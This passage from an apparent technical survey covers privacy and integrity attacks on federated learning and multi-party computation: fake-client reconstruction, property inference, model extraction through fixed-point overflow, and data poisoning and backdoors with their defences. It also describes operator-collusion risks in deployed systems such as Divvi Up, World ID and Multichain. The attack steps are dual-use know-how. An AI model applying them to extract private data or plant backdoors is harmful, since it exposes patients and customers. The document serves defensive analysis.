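A server can learn more by comparing sums from different rounds. For example, if A, B and C contribute to a sum of 12, and only B and C contribute to the next sum of 7, the server can subtract to get A's update, 5. The result is exact only if B's and C's updates stay the same, but updates normally change as the model improves.

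Lam and others got around secure aggregation in 2021 by having the server send the same model in every round. The attack also requires the clients to reuse the same data and the server to know who took part in each round, according to Pasquini and colleagues. It would not work in large phone networks, where most people take part only once.

A small group of hospitals that train together for many rounds is more exposed. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) describes an attack on such groups. It fits simple linear models to the sums from many rounds to infer a property of each client, such as whether it has a certain record. The server doesn't change the model or do anything else unusual, so the clients can't detect the attack. A minimum group size in each round doesn't prevent it, because the sums from two rounds can each include many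 clients while their difference contains only one. If clients always joined and left in fixed groups, subtracting one sum from another would isolate only a group's combined update.

### Noise and fake clients

Adding noise to the updates limits what any sum can reveal. When Pasquini and colleagues wrote, the server usually added the noise in deployed systems, but a malicious server can leave it out. If each client adds enough noise to protect itself, the total makes the model much less accurate. Distributed noise is a compromise in which each client adds a small amount and only the sum has enough noise to protect the clients.

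Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy*, used fake clients to break this combination of secure aggregation and distributed noise. The server fills a round with one real client, the victim, and devices it controls, which contribute zeros and no noise. The sum is then the victim's update with only the victim's noise. In a round of 100 clients, that noise has about a tenth of the standard deviation the victim would need to protect itself alone.

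The server also sends a model whose first-layer weights make each neuron respond to very few records. Many neurons capture the same record with different noise, so the server can group similar copies and average them to get a clearer image. The table shows how real clients in the same round protect the victim. Every round had 50 participants with 20 small photographs each.

| Real clients, including the victim | Share of the victim's images that the server could isolate |
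|---|---|
| 1 | 87% |
| 5 | 63% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 30 | 13% |
| 40 | 0% |

For the first row, the paper's text gives 95% instead of 87%. The isolated images are noisy, and some are unrecognisable.

An operator can add fake clients to a real federated learning system. Boenisch and colleagues cite a study in which Google researchers added 189 artificial devices to the training of Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. This example is not evidence that any operator has used fake clients to spy on users.

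To guard against fake clients, Bonawitz and colleagues require each client to register its own key in a directory, which stops the server from impersonating a registered device. But a key doesn't prove that an independent person owns the device, so the protection depends on who controls registration. If the server's operator can register devices, a minimum group size doesn't help, because fake clients count towards it. Fake clients could also fill a committee of decryptors, unless someone other than the server chooses its members.

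Boenisch and colleagues conclude that people should take part only if they trust the server or add enough noise themselves. They also considered generating the noise with MPC promising, but found that it required too much communication for large updates. *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025) reduces the communication by having clients send only part of each update. Three servers hold the updates in replicated shares and generate the noise together, so fake clients can't leave it out.

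One of the three servers could still add an error to the total. To detect this, each server computes the new model and sends the others a hash of it. Because the shares are replicated, altering one makes the hashes differ. Secure aggregation with a single server has no such check, so the server can change the finished model in any way. *When the Aggregator Cheats* suggests ELSA, a protocol that verifies the aggregation, but warns that its overhead would be high for models with billions of parameters.

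With several servers, privacy again depends on the operators not colluding. Kaminaga, Awaysheh and colleagues (2023) built a three-server prototype, *MPCFL*, on Sharemind, an existing MPC platform. Aggregating models for small image and activity datasets took 7 to 16 seconds per round with three clients.

### Checking updates that the server can't read

The masks that protect honest clients also hide bad updates. If every entry should lie between −1 and 1, a client can send 1,000 and dominate the average. Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol doesn't check whether values are in range. Google could detect an obviously broken sum and repeat the round with other clients, but a client that merely doubled its update might go unnoticed. In 2017, proving that a single client's values were in range would have taken more resources than the whole protocol.

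EIFFeL, a system from 2022, tests whether each client's update is valid without revealing the update. It expresses the test as a circuit of additions and multiplications, which the parties evaluate, and adds up only the updates that pass. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *MUDGUARD* that EIFFeL assumes most clients are honest. If at least half are malicious, the model may perform no better than guessing.

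MUDGUARD tolerates a malicious majority of clients by using several servers, most of which must be honest. The servers secretly compare the updates, group similar ones and add up each group separately, so malicious clients affect mainly their own group. Training ResNet-18 on small photographs took 48 seconds and 5,909 megabytes per round, compared with about 24 seconds and 758 megabytes for ordinary federated learning. Accuracy under attack averaged about 0.8% below that of ordinary training without attackers.

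Grouping can also expose an honest client's update. If the servers group an honest client, A, with two attackers, B and C, the attackers can subtract their own updates, 3 and 4, from the group's total of 12 to get A's update, 5. Wang and colleagues consider such grouping mistakes unlikely but can't rule them out. Each group therefore needs a minimum number of honest clients, but the servers can't count how many it has.

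## Poisoned inputs and leakage through correct outputs

A data owner can corrupt a jointly trained model without breaking the protocol by mislabeling its own records before sharing them. The servers will then train correctly on the mislabeled records. A participant may also learn about another's data by studying the finished model. The ideal functionality allows both attacks, so even a maliciously secure protocol doesn't prevent them.

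Most of these attacks also work without MPC, because a model reveals much the same information about its training data whether or not the parties used MPC to train it. MPC makes some of the attacks worse because nobody can inspect the training records or the queries, and because fixed-point arithmetic gives an attacker extra information for stealing the model.

### What a joint model reveals about a partner's data

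Suppose two banks pool their customer records to train a model that flags suspicious transactions. Each may want to hide facts about its customers as a group, such as the share of women or of high earners. *Leakage of Dataset Properties in Multi-Party Machine Learning* (Zhang, Tople and Ohrimenko, 2020) showed that one party can often infer such facts about another party's data from the joint model's predictions alone.

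1. The attacker makes up many possible versions of the partner's dataset from similar records. In half of them, for example, a third of the customers are women, and in the other half two thirds are.
2. It adds its own data to each version and trains a model on the result. The researchers used 100 such models.
3. It sends the same records, at most 1,000, to every model and notes the predicted probabilities.
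4. It trains a simple classifier to tell from these probabilities which kind of dataset a model learned from.
5. It sends the same records to the real joint model and applies the classifier to the answers.

The attacker follows the protocol and doesn't alter its data, but it needs extra records that resemble the partner's. In the tests on census and health data, each party contributed 2,000 records and the attacker had up to 10,000 more. The table shows how often the attacker chose the correct split from two options. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

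| Data and hidden property | Property included in training | Property removed |
|---|---|---|
| Census records, income | 98% | 96% |
| Census records, gender | 83% | 81% |
| Health records, number of claims | 75% | 71% |
| Health records, gender | 61% | 59% |
| Crime statistics, income | 78% | 60% |
| Online shop, product type (two rating classes) | 86% | 72% |

Removing the sensitive column often made little difference, because other columns carry the same information. In the census data, gender was related to five of the other eleven columns, including occupation. The attack worked even though the model predicted education level, which had almost no relation to gender. When the researchers invented an attribute unrelated to the prediction and tied it to only one other census column, the attack's accuracy fell to about chance. The leak depends on how many other columns reflect the hidden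 property.

These figures somewhat overstate how well the attack would work in practice, since the attacker only had to choose between two very different splits. The attack also did barely better than chance on gender in the health records. But the honest party gets only a modest benefit in return for the risk, as joining improved its model by between 0.58% and 5.9%.

### How much of a leak MPC can remove

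*Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (Faes, van den Berg and Amir Haeri, 2026) measures how much information the correct output still leaks. In the paper's simulation, hospitals summarise patterns of gene activity in patients' immune cells, and a coordinator merges the summaries into a common set of patterns. The main dataset covered 261 people, 162 of whom had lupus.

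The attacker tries to tell who took part by checking how closely a person's data fit the patterns. The attack's AUC is the probability that it ranks a random participant above a random outsider, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A coordinator who saw each hospital's summary reached an AUC of 0.906. Secure aggregation, which leaves only the merged result visible, reduced it to 0.609.

The remaining 0.109 above chance comes from the output the parties agreed to compute, so a stronger protocol wouldn't reduce it. This figure measures only one attack, and others might do better. The researchers also modelled secure aggregation instead of running it. Without secure aggregation, small hospitals were most exposed, with the attack's AUC rising from 0.61 at 130 patients per hospital to 0.98 at 20.

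The merged patterns also made it possible to predict a person's ancestry with an AUC of 0.81 and their sex with an AUC of 0.65. Faes and colleagues conclude that hospitals should treat the released patterns as potentially revealing. However, the attacker would need either that person's scores on the patterns, which stay at the hospital, or the gene data to calculate those scores. Anyone with the gene data could probably determine the person's sex without the patterns.

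### Stealing a model through permitted queries

A customer can also steal a model without altering any shares, as in the black-box attack by Carlini and colleagues. In their slides, they restrict this result to small fully connected ReLU networks with a few layers, 64-bit floating-point arithmetic and fully precise outputs.

The 2026 attack by Zhang and colleagues targets private inference, which seems to fall outside these limits because it uses fixed-point numbers and often replaces ReLU with a smooth function that is easier to compute on shares. The attack exploits the way fixed-point numbers wrap around when they overflow. Suppose a system can store whole numbers from −128 to 127, and a hidden value is 4x + 8 for an input x that the customer chooses. At x = 30 the value should be 128, but it wraps around to −128, and the output jumps. It jumps again at x = 94. The jumps are 64 apart and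 the range holds 256 values, so the weight is 256/64 = 4, and the bias is 128 − 4·30 = 8. A real network has many neurons, so an attacker also has to work out which neuron causes each jump.

The attack works at much lower precision than an earlier attack on smooth activations, which sometimes recovered only part of the network. It also works on networks whose layers have more neurons than inputs, which most earlier methods couldn't handle. An owner could presumably prevent the jumps by limiting the inputs so that no hidden value can wrap around, but checking those limits under MPC would take extra comparisons.

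Trieu, Javadi and Basilakis (2026), in *A Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Framework for Edge Intelligence*, conclude that MPC and homomorphic encryption need additional controls on the output to resist extraction. Two such controls are returning only labels and limiting queries.

### Whether hidden queries prevent detection

A company that can't read its customers' queries can still look for signs of extraction by watching for unusual numbers of queries from one account, but it can't check for strange inputs.

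Reading the queries wouldn't expose every attack either. To infer a property of the training data, Zhang, Tople and Ohrimenko's attacker sends at most 1,000 records drawn at random from ordinary data, so the queries would look like normal use.

The parties could also run a detector under MPC that examines each query and reveals only whether to block it. This would need more computation, and the system would have to store earlier queries as shares for comparison. It could also create a new leak. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi et al., 2023) showed that detectors that compare queries across customers can reveal what other customers asked.

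For example, a detector might block a query that closely resembles earlier ones. An attacker who suspects that a certain patient's scan has gone through the system could submit a near copy and see whether the detector blocks it. A detector that compares each customer's queries only with that customer's earlier ones avoids this problem, but an attacker can evade it by opening several accounts. Hidden queries therefore make detection harder and more resource-intensive, but still possible.

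### Training data that nobody can inspect

Organisations that pool readable data can check it for wrong labels, odd marks in the corner of an image or records that differ from the rest. MPC servers hold only random-looking shares, so nobody can inspect the records this way. In *UTrace*, Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) argue that MPC therefore increases the risk of poisoning, and note that stealthy attacks need to poison less than 1% of the training data.

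Defenders can't always remove poison from data they can read. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) created a poisoned dataset that a defender can't clean even when they know exactly how the attacker inserted the poison. The poison survived 11 data-level defences, including one in which another model paraphrased every record.

The servers could run automatic filters on the shares, with extra computation, but a filter can also leak information. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether another hospital's data include a particular scan. It submits a copy of the scan with a wrong label. If the filter deletes all copies of any duplicated record, it removes the mislabeled copy only if the other hospital submitted the same scan. The first hospital then queries the trained model to see whether it learned the wrong label. Debenedetti and colleagues describe this attack for ordinary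 training, and MPC wouldn't prevent it because the filter works as agreed.

### Giving each contributor one vote

One advantage of MPC against poisoning is that the data arrive already divided by owner. *SafeNet* (Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea, 2022) uses this division to limit the damage one owner can do. Each owner trains a model on its own computer, then secret-shares the model and a tenth of its data with the servers. The servers test every model on the combined data from all owners, discard the inaccurate models, and answer each query by a majority vote of the rest.

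The researchers compared this with training one joint model on all the owners' data. A single owner supplied 100 poisoned records, either to plant a backdoor or to make the model misclassify 100 chosen records. The data came from 20 owners for logistic regression on handwritten digits and from 10 for a neural network on pictures of clothing. "Uncertain" records are those a model classifies with low confidence.

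| Model and attack | Success against one joint model | Success against SafeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, backdoor | 100% | 0% |
| Logistic regression, uncertain records | 94% | 21% |
| Neural network, backdoor | 100% | 0% |
| Neural network, easy records | 100% | 0% |
| Neural network, uncertain records | 100% | 32% |

In the logistic regression test, the backdoor failed even when the attacker controlled 9 of the 20 owners. Attacks on uncertain records did better because honest models often disagree about those records or get them wrong anyway.

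The number of poisoned owners that SafeNet can tolerate depends on how accurate the honest models are. With m owners, t of them poisoned, and honest models that are wrong with probability p, the honest models cast about (1 − p)(m − t) correct votes. These form a majority if

t ≤ m(1 − 2p) / (2(1 − p)).

With ten owners, this allows four poisoned models if honest models are wrong 10% of the time, but only two if they are wrong 37.5% of the time. The calculation assumes honest models err independently. Models trained on similar data probably fail on the same difficult records, so protection may be weaker for those records.

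SafeNet can also give a guarantee for a single prediction. If 15 models vote for one class and 3 for the runner-up, the gap is 12 votes. Each poisoned owner could narrow it by at most 2, so five poisoned owners can't have changed the result.

The method also trained the neural network 39 times faster than a four-server maliciously secure system making ten passes over the data, and the ensemble was about as accurate as the joint model. Predictions took longer, 26 milliseconds instead of 3.5, because every model has to vote. Most of the extra prediction time disappears if the owners start from the same public network and retrain only its last layer.

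SafeNet works less well when each owner has too little data, or data too different from the others', to train a good model alone. On CIFAR-10 with ten owners, the ensemble classified 62.8% of images correctly, compared with 65% for a joint model. In the worst case, it would still classify 51.9% correctly with one poisoned owner and 39.8% with two.

### Adding noise inside the computation

Differential privacy can limit what a correct output reveals by adding noise. The servers have to generate this noise together, as in the three-server system for federated learning. Each server can contribute random numbers, which the protocol combines into noise that no server knows or can subtract.

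Chaudhari and colleagues offer the option of adding noise when the servers count votes. Replacing one owner's model can move one vote from one class to another, which changes two counts by 1 each. Adding Laplace noise with scale 2/ε to each count therefore gives ε-differential privacy for an owner's entire dataset, where a smaller ε means stronger protection.

The noise works best with many owners who mostly agree. With ε = 1 and two classes, it would overturn a vote of 15 to 5 about 1% of the time and a vote of 11 to 9 about 28% of the time. With only two banks, it would overturn even a unanimous vote 28% of the time.

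This guarantee also covers only one answer. Under the simplest accounting, keeping the total at ε = 1 over 1,000 queries would require 1,000 times as much noise per answer. More precise accounting reduces the noise needed, but a service that answers many queries would still have to add far more noise or stop answering.

The parties can instead add noise once, during training, which covers any number of later queries but lowers accuracy. In experiments outside MPC, Trieu and colleagues found that noisy training reduced accuracy on one time-series dataset by up to 35% for AlexNet and by less than 18% for the smaller LeNet. Noise is an even bigger problem for small medical studies. Faes and colleagues couldn't recover their gene patterns at any useful privacy level and estimate that they would need at least 1,000 patients.

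Noise added during training usually protects individual records, but it doesn't stop a bank from learning the share of women among its partner's customers, because that share hardly depends on any one customer. Hiding the share requires enough noise to mask the effect of a whole dataset, as in SafeNet's vote.

Removing duplicates before training can also invalidate the privacy guarantee. An attacker can submit many images that each resemble a target image but not each other. If the target is present, the filter removes all the attacker's images. One person's record then changes many training records, but the privacy calculation allowed for only one such change. Developers therefore have to include the filter in the calculation.

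### Checking inputs before training and auditing them later

Before training begins, owners could prove that their data meet certain conditions. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) describes one such system, Holmes, which uses zero-knowledge proofs to test whether a dataset has the expected distribution. This can catch crude manipulation, but 100 poisoned records among many thousands would hardly change any average. A laboratory could also sign its test results so that a hospital can't invent them, but the signature wouldn't prove that the label the hospital added is right.

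Some problems appear only after the model is in use, for example when a bank's model rejects a customer for no clear reason. Lycklama and colleagues point out that even a trusted auditor couldn't rely on the owners to hand over their data, because a dishonest one would supply a cleaned version. Their system, Arc, therefore has every owner commit to its data at training time. With each prediction, the customer gets a receipt that links the prediction to the model and the training data. In a later audit, the owners secret-share their data again, and the servers check the shares against the commitments before they examine anything.

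Recomputing an ordinary commitment under MPC would take a long time, so Arc uses a shortcut. It treats the data x₁ to x_d as the coefficients of a polynomial, and the servers evaluate

x₁β + x₂β² + … + x_dβᵈ

at a random point β. They can do this without exchanging messages, because β is public. A random mask hides the result when they open it. The owner then proves that the committed polynomial has the same value at β. As in the batch check for multiplications, an owner that changed any number would almost certainly fail.

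The table shows how long one pass through the training data took with semi-honest servers on a fast local network, and how much time the commitments added. The last column is for commitments based on SHA-3, a standard hash function.

| Model | Training | Added by Arc | Added by SHA-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 3,000 parameters | 119 s | 5 s | 545 s |
| LeNet, 431,000 parameters | 123 min | 1.3 min | 2.9 h |
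| AlexNet variant, 3.9 million parameters | 15 h | 4.1 min | 9.8 h |
| BERT, 85 million parameters | 5.4 days | 11 min | 1.1 days |

For single predictions, the checks took at least ten times as long as the prediction, but this was still a few seconds or minutes. A receipt is only 720 bytes.

Arc proves that the audited data are the same as the training data, but not that the data are genuine. The owners must also still have the data at the time of an audit, which may conflict with a duty to delete them. An audit produces another output, so a badly chosen audit question could reveal private records.

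### Tracing a wrong prediction to its source

Once the auditors have the right data, they need to find out whose data caused a wrong prediction. Arc partly removes the influence of one owner's data from the model and checks whether the error disappears. This works poorly if two owners submitted the same poisoned data, because removing one copy leaves the other in place.

UTrace instead scores each training record by the direction in which it pushed the model's weights. A record that pushed them towards the wrong prediction gets a high score. Each owner's score is the average of its highest record scores, typically the top 32, so that a large honest dataset can't hide a few poisoned records. Only the owners' scores become public. The system stores compressed gradients during training, so the owners don't have to supply their data again.

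Rose and colleagues compared UTrace with Camel, an earlier system that removes an owner's influence. Ten owners trained an image classifier, and one to four of them were malicious. The table shows the share of malicious owners that each system identified.

| Attack | UTrace, one malicious owner | UTrace, four | Camel's method, one | Camel's method, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 99.8% | 95.5% | 100% | 100% |
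| Backdoor with noisy labels | 99.5% | 95.3% | 22.1% | 0% |
| Errors for one group of images | 72.2% | 24.0% | 92.1% | 1.6% |
| Chosen image, correct labels | 50.0% | 0% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Backdoor, correct labels | 35.3% | 0.2% | 79.4% | 9.4% |

Rose and colleagues designed the noisy backdoor to defeat Camel's method. UTrace was much better at catching it, but both systems usually failed when several owners made tiny changes to correctly labelled images. UTrace accused innocent owners at most 0.15% of the time in these tests. The researchers caution that future attackers might escape the scoring with poisons that influence the model less directly.

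Tracing one error took less than a minute with semi-honest security on a local network, but more than six hours with malicious security on a wide-area network. On the local network, preparing the stored gradients took 374 hours with semi-honest security and 1,372 hours with malicious security.

UTrace also assumes that people who report errors are honest. A dishonest customer could make up a wrong prediction to incriminate a competitor who supplied data. Receipts like Arc's would limit such complaints to predictions that the service made.

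## What deployed systems can and cannot claim

Audits and error tracing under MPC protect data only if the servers' operators do not combine their shares. No protocol can enforce this, so anyone judging a real system needs to know who runs each server and who else can log in to it. Few operators publish this information. Of the two best-documented systems, one adds up browser measurements and the other compares iris scans, and neither trains a neural network.

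### Which systems run in production

Mozilla wants to know which websites load slowly in its Firefox browser without learning which sites each person visits. Firefox splits each measurement into two shares. One goes to Divvi Up, a service of the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group, and the other to a Mozilla server. Each server adds up the shares it receives, and Mozilla combines the two sums.

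By July 2026, Divvi Up had run for more than three years and processed over 4.5 billion reports from Firefox and other applications, according to *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here* (Jones and Geoghegan, 2026). The system is fast because it computes only sums, counts, histograms and similar statistics. A browser needs less than a millisecond to prepare its shares.

*Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026), a draft internet standard, describes the underlying protocol, DAP. Neither server sees a measurement as long as at least one of them follows the protocol. This guarantee is stronger than semi-honest privacy because it holds even if the other server cheats. But it doesn't cover the total, which a dishonest server can still change because the proofs used to reject malformed reports from browsers don't check the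 server's addition.

World, formerly Worldcoin, issues digital IDs meant to prove that the holder is a unique human. It uses MPC to check whether a newly scanned iris matches one already in its database. In March 2026, Biometric Update reported nearly 18 million verified people. Least Authority's *SMPC Protocol (Second Review)* (2024) audits a version with three semi-honest servers, any two of which could reconstruct an iris code. World and its partner company, Tools for Humanity, were to run two of the three.

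After the audit, World handed the servers to outside organisations. Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025) names the engineering company Nethermind and universities in Erlangen-Nuremberg, Berkeley and South Korea. A University of Tokyo laboratory joined in April 2026, according to Washinmura's *University of Tokyo Matsuo & Iseki Lab Participates in World's Decentralized* (2026).

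The table also includes Google's system for measuring advertising, which Ion and colleagues described more than five years ago. Their account doesn't show that the same system is still running in 2026.

| System | Agreed output | Who runs the servers | Adversary assumed | Published audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox measurements | Sums, counts, histograms | Mozilla and ISRG | Privacy holds if either server is honest | Jones and Geoghegan cite none |
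| World ID | Match or no match | Nethermind and several universities | Semi-honest, in the 2024 version | Least Authority, 2024, excluding deployment |
| Google advertising | Number of buyers and their total spending | Google and the advertiser | Semi-honest | None known |

Newer advertising measurement based on DAP is at an earlier stage. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol (DAP) Extensions for the Attribution API* (Thomson, 2026), a proposal for it, was published in February 2026, also as a draft.

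Ant Group's products come closest to machine learning, but outsiders can establish less about them. BestHub's *Privacy Computing Case Study* describes a platform that Jiangsu Bank and Ningbo Bank use for risk control, built on Ant's SecretFlow framework. DataFunSummit's *Privacy Computing* covers medical uses for insurers, hospitals, health authorities and device makers. Such descriptions of applications are weaker evidence than figures from a running service. BestHub also reports that two Ant products hold a Chinese national certificate for MPC in finance. A certificate shows that a product passed a set of tests, but a bank's customer would still need to know which protocol the bank chose and who runs its servers.

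### Why pooled shares leave no trace

If one of two server operators emails its shares to the other, the recipient can add each pair of shares and read all the data. Neither server has sent a false message in the protocol, so every tag and proof remains valid. The operators could do the same years later with shares from old backups.

Malicious security doesn't stop operators from pooling their shares, because it detects false messages and pooling requires none. The only safeguard is the assumption that the operators won't collude, which is a judgement about people and organisations.

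Mozilla's *Built for Privacy* (2023) bases this judgement on reputation. Mozilla argues that ISRG would have a strong incentive to refuse even if Mozilla asked it to cheat, because ISRG also runs Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates for websites. This is plausible, since ISRG has a lot to lose and no obvious use for browsing data. But the reputation argument has its usual limit, because pooling would come to light only through a whistle-blower, a leaked email or a court case.

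Suitable partners are also rare. According to Jones and Geoghegan, finding an independent organisation to run the second server is the hardest part of deploying MPC, harder than the cryptography.

### How separate servers fail together

An intruder can also get the data from both servers even if their operators don't collude. If an intruder has a 1% chance of breaking into each server in a given year, and the two risks are independent, the chance of breaking into both is 0.01%. If one administrator can log in to both servers, and an intruder has a 0.5% chance of stealing that person's password, the chance rises to about 0.51%, roughly fifty times as high.

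#### A shared cloud provider

In 2024, all of World's servers ran on Amazon's cloud, and Least Authority called this a single point of trust. Crowdfund Insider reported that each server was still an Amazon machine when the new operators took over in May 2025. An intruder with deep access to Amazon's systems might therefore reach servers that belong to universities on three continents.

Least Authority noted that, according to the research behind World's system, the servers would have to be in the same location to run fast enough.

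#### A shared administrator

Multichain, a service that moved cryptocurrency between blockchains, used MPC to control its funds. After Chinese police detained its chief executive in May 2023, the team learned that the server operators' access keys no longer worked. All the MPC servers ran under the chief executive's personal cloud account, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Multichain Halts Operations as CEO Zhaojun's Sister Now Detained by Chinese Authorities* (2023).

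In July, someone withdrew over $130 million without authorisation. Blockworks' *Multichain* reports that the full circumstances remain unknown. The withdrawals didn't require breaking any cryptography, because access to one account was enough to control every server.

#### Common software

Having independent operators run the servers doesn't protect against errors in the code they all install. Least Authority found that World's code misused a counter in ChaCha, a cipher that produces random-looking masks. While fixing this, World's developers discovered a worse error that had kept the counter at 0. A cipher whose counter never changes can repeat its masks, which is as risky as reusing a Beaver triple. Least Authority didn't report what, if anything, this error had exposed.

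DAP makes this avoidable, because anyone can write a compatible server from the public specification. Jones and Geoghegan hope others will, but they offer Divvi Up's own server program, Janus.

The software that creates the shares is another common point of failure. Mozilla develops Firefox and also runs one of the two servers, so it could in principle release an update that sends measurements straight to itself, though it would risk detection because Firefox's code is public. World's scanning device likewise handles the iris image before any secret sharing.

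#### Legal compulsion

A court that orders one operator to hand over its data gets only random-looking numbers. But Mozilla and ISRG are both American organisations, so a US court could in principle order both to hand over the shares they still hold. The operators can limit this risk by deleting shares as soon as they have added them up. World can't do that, because it needs the stored iris codes for every new comparison.

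### Remedies and their limits

Operators in different countries are harder to compel as a group. World's university partners are in Germany, South Korea, the United States and Japan, though this helps less if one American company owns all the machines. But distance slows the computation. If a training run needs 10,000 sequential rounds of messages and each takes 100 milliseconds, the servers spend about 17 minutes waiting.

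Trusted hardware can make it harder for an operator to read its own server's share. The program runs in a protected area of the processor, and the other parties can verify which program is running. Least Authority suggested either trusted hardware or a maliciously secure protocol to keep World's servers from deviating from the protocol. World was still developing the hardware protection in May 2025. Trusted hardware has its own side channels, and one flaw could expose every server if they all use the same type of chip.

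Refreshing the shares protects against an intruder who breaks into one server after another. The servers jointly add shares of zero, such as 6 and −6. The shares 11 and 10 of the secret 5 become 1 and 4 modulo 16, which still add up to 5. An intruder who copied the 11 last year and steals the 4 today gets 15, which is useless. This works only if the servers delete every old copy, and it doesn't stop operators who collude, because they can pool their current shares.

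Traceable secret sharing is meant to deter operators from selling their shares. An investigator who obtains a leaked share, or a device that uses it, can identify the server it came from. But the investigator has to find the leak first, and colluding operators who hold enough shares can reconstruct the data and sell only the data, which needn't contain any trace of the shares.

These remedies mostly make collusion harder or riskier. A consortium can apply several of them, but it still has to decide which operators to trust.

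### Framework defaults and marketing claims

In 2024, the Worldcoin Foundation advertised its new MPC system with the phrase "Perfect Secrecy". In cryptography, this means that a message or share reveals nothing about the secret. That is true of a single share, but it doesn't describe a whole system. Least Authority warned that one malicious server could compromise World's protocol.

The earlier version also computed in the clear how many bits differed between two iris codes, according to Crowdfund Insider. These distances can expose a stored code to someone who can submit codes of their choice. If the stored code is 1011, submitting 0000 gives a distance of 3 and submitting 1000 gives 2, so the first stored bit must be 1. The 2025 version reveals only whether two codes match.

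Mozilla's *Data Collection* also leaves out a condition when it describes statistics computed without revealing individual data to anyone outside the user's device. Under the draft standard, this holds only if at least one server is honest. The documentation does mention added noise, which prevents a total over very few users from exposing one of them.

Readers can learn little about a system's security from the name of its framework. CrypTen, for example, assumes semi-honest parties. Trieu and colleagues used it for private inference on edge devices, with health monitoring as one possible application, and noted that it supports encrypted connections. Encryption keeps eavesdroppers out, but it does not stop a server from altering its own share and sending it over the same connection. A hospital that sees "secure computation" and "encrypted communication" in a product description could easily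 assume that the system also detects cheating.

Other frameworks offer a choice of protocols or privacy techniques. MP-SPDZ's *Getting Started* presents the software as a tool for benchmarking protocols, some secure only against semi-honest adversaries and others against malicious ones. Ant Group's SecretFlow supports federated learning, trusted hardware and homomorphic encryption as well as MPC, so a product built on it may not use MPC at all.

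Customers can't make up for a weak default on their own. *From Models to Services* evaluated 50 defences for language-model services and found that customers need the provider's cooperation to adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against that provider.

### Known breaches

As of late 2026, no breach of a production MPC system for machine learning appears to be publicly documented. The closest known case is Multichain, but its servers protected money, so the loss was immediately obvious. Theft of medical records could go unnoticed, because copying them leaves the originals in place.

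The lack of known breaches is weak evidence of security. Parties that collude by pooling their shares leave no trace in the protocol, and a backdoor may not reduce a model's accuracy. There have also been few systems to attack. Even if ten systems had each run for three years without a breach, a breach rate of about 10% per system per year would still be statistically plausible. Attackers also often have easier targets, such as the hospitals and banks that hold the original records.

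The record does suggest that these systems don't often fail in ways that everyone would notice. It says little about quiet copying or tampering.

### A hospital consortium's choice

Suppose five hospitals want to train a model that predicts which patients will need intensive care, and all five will receive the finished model. They could hire two operators to run a semi-honest protocol, or three to run a maliciously secure protocol that tolerates one dishonest server.

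| What might happen | Two servers, semi-honest | Three servers, maliciously secure |
|---|---|---|
| One operator studies the data on its server | Records stay hidden | Records stay hidden |
| One operator tampers with training | It can plant a backdoor or expose who was a patient | The others detect it and stop |
| Two operators pool their shares | They can read everything | They can read everything |
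| One server stops responding | Training stops | Training stops |
| A hospital submits false records | The model learns from them | The model learns from them |
| Someone studies the finished model | It may reveal patient data | It may reveal patient data |

Adding the third server increases the number of pairs of operators who could collude from one to three. It also increases the risk from intruders. If each server independently has a 1% chance of being compromised during the project, the chance that intruders compromise at least two servers, enough to expose all the records, is 0.01% with two servers and 0.03% with three.

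The comparison is different for tampering, because an intruder needs only one server to falsify the training in the two-server system. The chance that at least one of the two is compromised is about 2%. In the three-server system, an intruder with one server can only stop the training. Falsifying it without detection takes two servers, and the chance that two are compromised is again 0.03%.

Although it needs more computing time, the three-server system is the better choice for these hospitals, because a hidden fault in the model could harm patients. This holds only if the third operator is independent. If one of the first two operators also had administrator access to the third server, that operator could read every record on its own, and the hospitals would be safer with two servers.

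Whichever system they choose, the hospitals should state exactly what it protects. Kotevska, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence*, propose six questions that a testable privacy claim has to answer. For the three-server system, the answers might be:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What does the system protect? | Patient records |
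| From whom? | The operator of any one server |
| Through which channel? | The messages and shares on that server |
| What may others learn? | The finished model and the number of records from each hospital |
| What is the guarantee? | Malicious security with abort, if at most one server is dishonest |
| What is the evidence? | A security proof, a code audit and a list of everyone with access to each server |

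This claim doesn't cover a hospital's participation. Kotevska and colleagues describe an invented consortium in which a partner could combine a public membership list with the timing of training rounds to infer when a certain type of hospital contributed data. Each protection would still work as promised. To hide this too, the hospitals could all upload files of the same size on the same dates, with those that had nothing new to add sending dummy records.
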